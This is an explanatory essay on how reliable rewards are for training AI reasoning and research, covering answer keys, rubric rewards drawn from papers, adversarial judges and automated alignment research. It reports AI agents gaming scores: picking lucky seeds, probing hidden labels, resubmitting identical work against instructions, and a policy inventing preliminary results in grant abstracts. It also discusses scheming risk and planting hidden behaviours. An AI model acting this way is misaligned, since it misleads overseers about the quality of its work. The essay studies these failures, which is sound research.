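The opposite mistake is to accept a solution that should fail. An answer key accepts the attempt that miscounts the multiples of 5 and computes 1000 − 500 − 100 = 400, because the final answer is correct. A policy may also give an answer that has little to do with its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to detect this.

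The first, causal importance, measures how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short after each token and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after k of its T reasoning tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them, then

causal importance = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If the model gives 400 a probability of 0.95 before it starts to reason, and this never changes, the causal importance is 0 because the reasoning had no effect. If the probability is 0.10 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the rest, the causal importance is about 0.22, using natural logarithms.

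The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers remove any explicit statement of the answer, then give the reasoning to another language model, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, most of them puzzles and algorithmic problems, with reward based only on the answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. On the tasks that ended with low values of both, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. On the other tasks, final accuracy was 18 points higher when the model was trained with reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Training against an answer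 key seems to preserve useful reasoning when the model needs it to earn reward, and to do little to preserve it otherwise.

Having the model imitate a few worked solutions first was surprisingly effective. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it with answer-based reward as before. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without this fine-tuning, and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Final accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50% with enough examples. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy, and needed no worked solutions, but it didn't reliably help on tasks the model almost never solved.

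Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. The attempt with 1000 − 500 − 100 could score well on both, since the model may have relied on that calculation and any reader can see that it gives 400. Rahman and colleagues come closer by asking a language model whether the reasoning logically supports the answer. In mathematics, it did so for a far smaller share of the Llama model's correct answers than of the Qwen models'. Imitating long worked solutions raised the share. But when 70% of the keys were wrong, a base Llama model improved substantially only if it had also been trained further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

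### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) is one of several works that describe an unreliable reward by its false-positive and false-negative rates, which also determine the quantity J introduced earlier. It examines whether learning collapses beyond some level of noise. When a key is wrong, however, the average rates don't show what happens on each problem. With 300 as the key to the counting problem, the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts five of the six wrong ones, so J is 1 − 5/6 − 1 = −0.83. More attempts at this problem only reinforce the mistake, and whether it averages out depends on the other problems.

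This explains why corrections for random errors don't repair a wrong key. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, the researchers randomly rewarded 10% of wrong attempts and withheld reward from 20% of correct ones. One of their corrections replaces each reward with

(reward − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

An accepted attempt then gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Over many attempts, these rewards average 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones, and accuracy stayed close to that of training with clean rewards. But if the key is 300 when the right answer is 400, every correct attempt gets −0.14, so averaging can't remove the error. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction from the same work on wrong keys and found no consistent improvement, even with the true error rates.

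Unrelated mistakes in different keys can still largely cancel, as incorrect majority votes seem to do. Mistakes with a common source are more dangerous. If one author forgets the overlap in every counting problem, training consistently teaches the policy to forget it too. The model's own errors can also be a common source. When its own wrong answers were used as keys, Zhu and Kang's model earned about two and a half times as much reward as it did with correct keys, because it was already likely to give those answers. Its outputs also became less varied.

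A preference for the reference's method is unlikely to cancel out across problems if the references all come from one textbook or one model, because the same style then has an advantage on every problem. The effect of rewarding bad reasoning may or may not cancel out. Miscounting the multiples of 5 happens to give 400 here, but the same mistake will usually give a wrong answer on other problems, where grading against an answer key will penalise it. A shortcut that gives the right answer throughout a task is never penalised this way, so the written reasoning can become steadily less informative.

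When a judge gives partial credit, consistent errors can also put models in the wrong order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies when a judge's scores can recover the true ranking of models. With only two possible scores, a judge that makes the same kinds of error for every model still ranks them correctly, as long as it is better than chance. With three or more, it may not, even with unlimited data. Suppose one model always gets halfway, while another solves 40% of problems and gets nowhere on the rest. Their true averages are 0.5 and 0.4. If a judge scores complete solutions and failures correctly but recognises half-finished work only a fifth of the time and otherwise gives it zero, the averages become 0.1 and 0.4, and the order reverses. Averaging the scores of several judges that make the same error would not correct the order.

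## Can published papers serve as references for research tasks?

A published paper can serve as a reference even without an answer key, because it records a goal, the constraints its authors faced and a method that met the goal well enough to publish. Developers can turn a paper into a training problem by extracting the goal, hiding the method from the policy, and grading the policy's own plan against criteria drawn from the paper. The criteria should be loose enough that plans using other valid methods can also pass.

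Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied this idea to papers in machine learning, medicine and the quantitative sciences. Their policy runs no experiments. It only writes a plan, which a researcher could then refine and carry out. For machine learning they prepared 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICLR, two leading conferences:

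1. A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, reads the paper and picks out up to three new ideas.
2. For each idea, it describes the situation the authors were in when they needed it, including the constraints and uncertainties but no unnecessary hints about the solution. This description is the research goal.
3. It writes 15 criteria for a good plan and summarises the paper's approach as a reference solution. The criteria can't concern results, because a plan has none.
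4. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, keeps ten of the criteria and selects the best goal from each paper.

In training, the policy sees only the goal. The grader is a frozen copy of the starting model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it also sees the criteria and the reference solution. It begins by listing the plan's weaknesses, because it was too lenient without this step. For each criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part must cover everything the criterion asks for, give specific details, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems, and agree with the rest of the plan. A single violation fails the criterion. The reward is

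reward = criteria met / 10 − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or isn't enclosed in the required markers, and 0 otherwise. The policy's reasoning before the plan doesn't count towards the limit. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early runs, which is a common problem with rubric rewards.

### Grading one plan

One of the published goals asks for a system that improves the documentation of software tools for language models, based on the models' experience with those tools. The system must be fully automated, work for many tools and keep up as the tools change. The starting model proposed logging each use of a tool, comparing the logs with the documentation, and having a language model write corrections. Claude-4-Sonnet, one of the judges in the final tests, graded this plan on all ten criteria, including these three:

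- **The system needs no manual work.** Met. The pipeline collects the logs, writes the corrections and checks them automatically.
- **It learns by trial and error, as people do with a new tool.** Not met. The plan monitors how models already use the tools but never experiments with them.
- **It stops revising when successive versions of the documentation are similar enough.** Not met. The plan has no stopping rule.

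The plan met four of the ten criteria when graded by Claude-4-Sonnet, which would give a reward of 0.4, and only two when graded by GPT-5-Thinking. GPT-5-Thinking even failed it on automation, because the plan states that it needs no human annotation but uses a classifier trained on human-annotated edits.

The criterion about manual work repeats a requirement from the goal, so a policy can partly meet it by restating the question. The criterion about trial and error comes close to requiring the paper's own method, so a system that learns from logs of real use would fail it even if it worked just as well.

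### Expert and model judgements

Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the trained model and the starting model for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the starting model's. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the starting model's for two. These unanimous results add little to the 70% figure, since three independent votes at that rate would produce about 34 unanimous wins and three losses. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

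The experts preferred the trained model's plans for meeting the requirements (77.1% of comparisons), soundness (72.5%) and predicted outcomes (73.4%), but preferred them less than half the time for clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%). Training had made the plans more thorough but also more complicated.

Three leading models, acting as judges, found relative gains of 12% to 22% across the three groups of papers. In machine learning, they judged that the share of criteria met rose from 25.6% to 31.4%. The human experts were far more lenient, putting the shares at 73.8% and 79.8%, but found almost the same gain in percentage points.

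Outside machine learning, the evidence comes only from model judges, and they disagreed. In overall comparisons on medical goals, GPT-5-Thinking preferred the trained model's plans 61% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 69%, but Claude-4-Sonnet only 29%. Claude-4-Sonnet may be the least reliable of the three, since it agreed with the majority of the machine-learning experts only half the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5-Thinking.

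The model trained on medical papers also improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals, and it did better on recent preprints than the model trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that training teaches general qualities of a good plan. If so, much of the benefit may not depend on the contents of any particular paper.

### Which parts of the method matter?

In smaller experiments, Goel and colleagues trained a 4B model and removed or changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the percentage of criteria met, as judged by Claude-4-Sonnet.

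| Plans from | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 3.4 |
| Full method | 29.7 |
| Full method, no criteria from the paper | 20.9 |
| Full method, no general guidelines | 19.8 |
| Full method, with a KL penalty | 23.3 |
| Full method, without selecting the best goals | 28.8 |
| The reference solutions themselves | 24.1 |

The criteria and the guidelines both appear to matter. The comparison is biased towards the full method, because the test used the same kinds of criteria and guidelines as the training. But model judges that compared whole plans without seeing the criteria also preferred the full method to the guidelines-only version in 63% of comparisons, and to the criteria-only version in 69%. Imitation did badly again. The fine-tuned model copied the style of the reference solutions, down to the same first word, but began to miss explicit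 requirements.

The most surprising result is the low score of the reference solutions. They summarise papers accepted at leading conferences, yet they met less than a quarter of the criteria drawn from those papers, and a trained 4B model scored higher. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the summaries leaving out important details. This is plausible, but it also means that a high score depends heavily on how fully a plan is written out, and a vague account of good research can score lower than a detailed account of mediocre research.

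In the main training run, the grader's score also rose without a matching gain in quality. The frozen grader's scores rose steadily, but after about step 120 Claude-4-Sonnet's scores no longer rose as fast. Later plans contained superfluous details, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. On cost and effort, the frozen grader's scores rose while Claude-4-Sonnet's fell. The experts' low opinion of the plans' feasibility supports Claude-4-Sonnet's scores on this point, even though the researchers had stopped at step 100 to avoid the worst of the problem.

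### Criteria from the question and criteria from the paper

If a criterion only repeats the question, the policy can earn credit by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this criterion leakage. To measure it, Wang, Lu and colleagues gave a language model each question with its criteria and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The model identified 31.3% of the criteria for Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals and 34.1% for their preprint goals.

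To reduce leakage, Wang and colleagues have a language model divide each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. The question comes only from the goal and background, and the reference answer only from the method and experimental design. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes ten criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and the reference answer. The researchers merge the two lists, remove duplicates and keep the ten most important criteria. They built 20,000 problems this way from papers in computer science, physics and economics, and measured leakage of 3.7%.

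That figure needs some caution because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the criteria and checked them for leakage. Leakage also isn't always a fault. If a goal requires full automation, for example, a grader should check for it.

Another experiment casts more doubt on how much the hidden part of the paper contributes. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7B model by self-distillation, giving the criteria only to the teacher, and varied where the criteria came from. The table shows the percentage of criteria the model met on new papers, separately for the proposed method and the experimental design.

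| Source of the criteria | Method | Experimental design |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Question only | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| Question and the paper's answer | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| Both lists merged | 14.2 | 10.5 |

Criteria written from the question alone did better than criteria written with the paper's answer. They produced about 70% of the full gain on the method and nearly 90% on the experimental design, so a model that had read only the question could have supplied most of the benefit. The differences are small, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the question-only criteria may have come out ahead by chance. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a paper is valuable as a reference because of its hidden method.

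The complete recipe adds a second stage that uses the criteria as the reward for GRPO. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 22.2 to 27.8 for the 1.7B model, from 29.7 to 34.8 for a 4B model and from 33.7 to 38.6 for an 8B model. SFT on the reference answers changed the averages by less than one point and made the 8B model slightly worse. The reference answer also helped the teacher less than the criteria did, probably because it describes only one of many acceptable plans.

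The second stage had mixed results. On the machine-learning goals of Goel and colleagues, adding GRPO after self-distillation raised the 1.7B model's criteria score from 6.8% to 8.4%. But when three model judges compared its plans with the starting model's, its win rate fell from 73.6% to 68.2%. Judges found its plans more novel but less sound. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, since the model wrote longer plans to match more criteria. No human experts judged the plans, so the true size of the improvement is uncertain.

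### Learning to pass as a reference

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses no criteria. Its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning, trains a judge and a policy together. The judge reads a problem and one answer, then estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set rather than the policy. This probability is the policy's reward. The judge keeps training on reference answers and the policy's latest attempts, so a trick that fools it should soon stop working.

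Suppose the policy answers 400 in a quarter of its attempts at the counting problem, and the judge receives equal numbers of answers from the policy and the reference. Four reference answers of 400 then appear for every one from the policy, so a perfect judge would give 400 a 0.8 probability of coming from the reference, and 300 a probability of 0. The policy learns to answer 400. Once it always does, the judge can't distinguish the two sources and gives 400 a probability of 0.5.

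Bou and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with exact answers. A 0.6B policy learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 94.9% accuracy when a 4B judge supplied the reward, and 93.8% when an exact verifier did. The difference is within the margin of error, and the policy trained for longer with the judge. With a 0.6B judge, accuracy was 86.1%. On a chemistry task, working out a molecule's formula from a text code for its structure, the policy reached 81.6% with the best judge and 67.9% with the verifier. This may be because the judge can give different scores to the answers in a group even when all of them are wrong. However, plain SFT on the answers reached 94.5%, so this task hardly needed reinforcement learning.

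The next experiment shows why the judge has to keep learning. The policy was told only to write a plausible research abstract, while all the references were biomedical. With a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they stayed about as varied as at the start.

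In the last experiment, a policy with 32 billion parameters wrote an abstract for a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only the grant's title. The judge had 235 billion parameters. To test the result, the researchers showed evaluators a title with the real abstract and a generated one, and asked which was generated. The evaluators were biomedical PhDs and PhD students, and five leading language models. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices. Random guessing would give 50%.

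| Writer of the generated abstract | People fooled | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 44 | at most 4 |
| Policy after training | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 0 |

The human figures have margins of error of about seven to nine points, so the rise from 44% to 55% could partly be chance. The improvement against model judges is much clearer, though those judges still identified the generated abstract about two thirds of the time.

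### What does passing as a real grant prove?

An abstract that fools the evaluator resembles a funded one, but it doesn't necessarily propose good research. Even before training, the 32B policy fooled people more often than three leading commercial models. The commercial models' more recognisable style is a more likely explanation than better scientific ideas from the 32B policy.

A multiplication question determines its answer, so a policy can pass reliably only by being right, whereas a grant title leaves almost everything about the project undetermined. Given a title about treating acute kidney injury with an antioxidant nanomedicine, the trained policy wrote an abstract claiming that preliminary studies in mice had shown its treatment to work better than a leading drug candidate. The policy had seen only the title and had done no such studies. The real project used different particles,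 made from tellurium and caffeic acid. Yet the invented abstract fooled all five model judges and most of the people who saw it.

The reward encourages this kind of invention because real abstracts often report preliminary results, so an abstract that honestly reports none may be easier to identify as generated. Bou and colleagues propose giving real research results to both the policy and the judge, which would let the judge check such claims. But the judge would still have learned only from funded grants, and without rejected proposals for comparison, it has no direct way to learn what makes one proposal better than another.

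None of the three studies tested whether a plan works when someone carries it out. The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, whose experts predicted in 73.4% of comparisons that the trained model's plan would lead to better results. Machine-learning plans would be the easiest to test, because the experiments run on a computer, but Goel and colleagues note that current AI agents struggle even with those. Until someone runs the experiments, it is unclear whether plans that meet more criteria succeed more often. More papers won't settle this, because papers mostly describe methods that worked and rarely include plans that looked just as sound but failed.

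## Why do references fail for research without a single answer, and what could replace them?

A published paper at least records one approach that worked. Many research questions have no such record, and experts may never agree on the answers to some of them. Grading by reference assumes that someone knows a good answer, that the grader can recognise an attempt that matches it, and that the references cover everything that deserves credit. The counting problem meets all three conditions because people know that the answer is 400, a program can usually recognise it, and every correct method leads to it.

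Wei explains in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that once someone has worked out an answer key, grading each attempt takes almost no time. He argues that AI learns a task most easily when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when checks are fast, easy to run in bulk, closely tied to quality and able to rank solutions. Research often doesn't meet these conditions. His example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which someone could propose in seconds but would need years to test.

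### Two open questions in AI alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One open question is whether a model trained to be less deceptive stays that way after later reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies training methods against deception and nine other faults but does not test this. Nobody can write an answer key before running the experiment. Even then, a second sound experiment might give a different result because it used another model or another measure of deception, so agreement with the first result is a poor test of the second experiment's quality. A researcher who discovered that the usual measure is misleading would deserve a lot of credit, but probably wouldn't get any under a rubric drawn from the first experiment.

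A more conceptual question is how far a set of safety experiments should lower the estimated risk that a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. Suppose the estimate starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers reveal nothing about scheming. The risk is then

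0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

or about 50 times as high. The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can look up whether 10% is the right figure for the theory. If the reference is one expert's estimate, a matching attempt shows only that the policy agrees with that expert.

### Does grading by reference penalise novelty?

Depending on what the grader compares, references may train a model to repeat what people already know, which is a common objection to them. A grader that compares only final answers rewards a new method as fully as a familiar one, but a judge that looks for the reference's steps may mark the new method down.

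A reference can also cap the reward, since an attempt that improves on the reference can score no higher than a perfect match. Rubrics relax this limit, which is how the small model Goel and colleagues trained could outscore the reference solutions.

A grader can credit an answer that departs from the reference if it has another way to check that the answer works, such as running the code, following the proof or measuring the result. Without such a check, it can't reliably tell a good new idea from a bad one. Removing the reference doesn't solve this problem, because human reviewers also compare new ideas with what they already believe. The objection is therefore mostly wrong about graders that test a result, but it is right about graders that reward similarity, and it matters most for conceptual research, where there is no other way to check an idea.

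### Carlsmith's case for optimism

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some tasks aim to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary empirical science has experiments, but no single number determines whether an experiment was worth running or what its results mean. In conceptual research, which for him includes philosophy, futurism and overall safety strategies, people can only evaluate a claim by thinking and arguing about it. The question about deception is empirical, and the question about the risk of scheming is largely conceptual.

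Carlsmith is optimistic about automating empirical alignment research because people have been fairly good at evaluating empirical science. Physics and biology have made clear progress, and experts largely agree on what it is. He attributes this to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. A mistaken interpretation of one experiment usually implies predictions about others, so someone can eventually show it is wrong. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate sciences such as biology, and the evaluation methods they develop should help with alignment too.

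His immediate goal is also fairly modest. He wants AI researchers that match the best human experts, and their work should be easier to evaluate than superhuman work. These AIs could then run many experiments on ways to check conceptual research. He is more worried about conceptual research, because disagreements in philosophy and politics can last for centuries. He also accepts that even a safety assessment based entirely on experiments is partly conceptual, since someone has to decide what the experiments show overall.

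However, the good record that Carlsmith describes belongs to human scientists. A reviewer usually has reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. A commenter on his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that AI companies can always fall back on objective measures of capability, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment researchers, by contrast, ultimately depend on human judgement, and some of their failures may be permanent.

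### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) develop this worry in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They are concerned that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if none of the agents is scheming. They call a task crisp if experts can check it and agree on the result, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

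They argue that ordinary experiments contain many such tasks. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide what behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the response. Researchers also can't safely measure how a powerful model would act if it had the chance to cause serious harm, which is what matters most. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the proxies reveal.

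Human researchers face the same difficulties. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to find:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and thereby reveal the purpose of the test to the model it is testing.
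3. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people, which makes it harder to see how the pieces of evidence depend on each other.
5. Solutions for very advanced AI may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The first reason doesn't by itself mean that training makes the research worse. Suppose an agent makes ten obvious mistakes and ten subtle ones, and reviewers miss one of the obvious mistakes and eight of the subtle ones. If training then removes nearly all the obvious mistakes, reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors, but the number they miss falls from nine to about eight. The research gets worse only if training also creates new subtle errors, for example by rewarding arguments that are more persuasive than sound. This does happen with weak graders. Rentschler and Roberts's policy,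 for example, learned to insist that its answers were correct.

There is also good evidence that models share mistakes. For example, nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes. The argument about solutions that people can't follow is more speculative. Bowkis and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and they acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch.

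In the forum discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter replies that people who seem too slow to react to safety research may be right to give weak evidence little weight. If they were as cautious about AI-generated assessments, misleading ones would do less harm. Another suggestion is that better interfaces could help people extract useful evidence from a large volume of mediocre work. Both replies address overconfidence, but neither provides a reward for training better researchers. Chen and colleagues respond to the paper by automating only tasks with benchmarks, so they can measure whether a method works. This avoids much of the problem, but only where a good benchmark exists.

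### Past research as a test

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ends, so that the results are known but the agents can't have memorised them. Researchers could also use older models, whose training data ends earlier, to have more finished projects to choose from. This restores the assumption that someone knows a good answer, but the references still cover only what the original researchers thought of.

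In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

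The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which one reviewer called "a 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar faults, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

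These reviews may be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the reviewers' main objections concern poor data and unsupported conclusions, flaws that a reader could find without knowing the original results. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

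Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would receive at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. Even with a 75% chance of success for each paper, both would fail about one time in 16. The logs are more informative than the number of rejections because they show the same mistakes in separate runs. They can't show whether newer models would make those mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to test several.

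### Replacing the reference with a measurement

If researchers can measure whether a method works, they don't need an example of a good method. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has supported two studies of this approach. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. This imitates the situation in which people have to supervise an AI that is more capable than they are. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

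PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and the strong model scores 75% with weak supervision, then the PGR is 0.75.

The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared the results. A judge that graded the agents' methods by similarity to the researchers' would have missed this improvement.

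The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best result. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct labels from whether the score rose. On a programming task, agents ran the code that the model was supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, but they detected and disqualified such entries, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

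The best method transferred fairly well to other data, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened the results in programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the technical report lists its PGR as 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale.

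The measurement also depends indirectly on an answer key. The agents had no reference for how to do the research, but scoring their results required correct labels for the test examples. People supervising an AI more capable than themselves may not have such labels.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per method. Each benchmark measured the share of the distance to a perfect score that the method closed:

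share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method has to improve results on every benchmark to score well. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly did well in a separate test where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This supports using several different measures, which makes it harder to raise the score through a weakness in any one of them.

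Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 methods. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. Requiring them to propose more novel methods worked at least as well on the benchmarks for the two faults tested. In the multi-turn test, however, it helped with one fault and hurt with the other, so novelty alone is a poor substitute for a good measure.

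The side effects are larger than the study's summary suggests. A method failed the general-ability check only if its loss was statistically significant, so a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The agents also still tried to cheat. A monitor and a full review found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agents reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance.

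Resubmitting the same work can raise a noisy score substantially. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 identical submissions will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 100 will score 2.5 above it. This effect dominated another experiment, in which a team of Claude agents was asked to improve an essay about the influence of AI on safety researchers, with language models as judges. Identical drafts received scores as far apart as 3.0 and 5.75. The agents noticed this and began resubmitting the same text. The researchers told them to try something new, but they later went back to resubmitting. After about 150 submissions, the essay had hardly changed. A repeat with a different model had the same result.

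The same researchers ran two other tasks with clearer measures. In one, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts, and their score rose steadily. The researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but questioning the agents during the run revealed that one had made more than ten nearly identical submissions to exploit noise in the score. In the other, the agents had to plant in a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then devised harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. This was the most successful of the three runs, and a repeat went similarly.

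Three runs can't establish that agents do better research without a score to optimize, because the tasks differed in many other ways and the agents in the successful run still had a clear idea of what success meant. The cases do show that researchers can miss misconduct whether they rely on a rising score or on their general impression. They also suggest that adding a language-model judge doesn't make a fuzzy task measurable.

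### Training on checkable tasks

Developers could also train a model on tasks they can check and hope that it becomes better at research they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it learns to design better ones. The tasks seem closely related, and good predictions require some understanding of how models behave. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model learns to predict a flawed measure. Without a way to grade the new tests it designs, nobody can tell whether the training helped.

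Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues consider this weak evidence that training on checkable tasks helps with fuzzy ones, because people can judge writing fairly well and developers can train on those judgements directly. A study by Kirgis and colleagues is mildly discouraging. Its agents were strong at programming, which is easy to check, but poor at judging when an idea deserved a better test. However, the study didn't vary the training, so it can't show how much additional training on checkable tasks would help.

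Past research could provide a direct test. Researchers could train one group of models on checkable tasks, leave another group without that training, and compare their work on finished projects that neither group has seen. Even a clear success would leave some doubt about unsolved problems, because the test would include only projects that people managed to finish.

Wen and colleagues hope to get around this with better weak-to-strong methods. If a method could reliably extract what a strong model knows using imperfect supervision, developers could use it to train graders for fuzzy research. The weak result on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that such a method is still some way off.

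### Critique and debate

A reviewer who can't judge a whole research project might still be able to judge one disputed step. In AI debate, two models defend opposing answers and each tries to expose the weakest point in the other's case, so a person only has to judge that point. In a simpler version, one model criticises another's work. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof verifier showed that this can work without a reference, but experts had first taught the verifier a standard that applies to every proof.

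In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. An outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. They also responded to serious criticism mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Better criticism will not help much unless the agent can work out how to respond to it.

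Bowkis and colleagues identify two further problems. Some of the smaller questions are still hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The answers also have to be combined, and existing forms of debate don't handle pieces of evidence that share an assumption. In the ten-paper example, a judge could assess every paper correctly and still underestimate the risk fifty-fold by treating the papers as independent.

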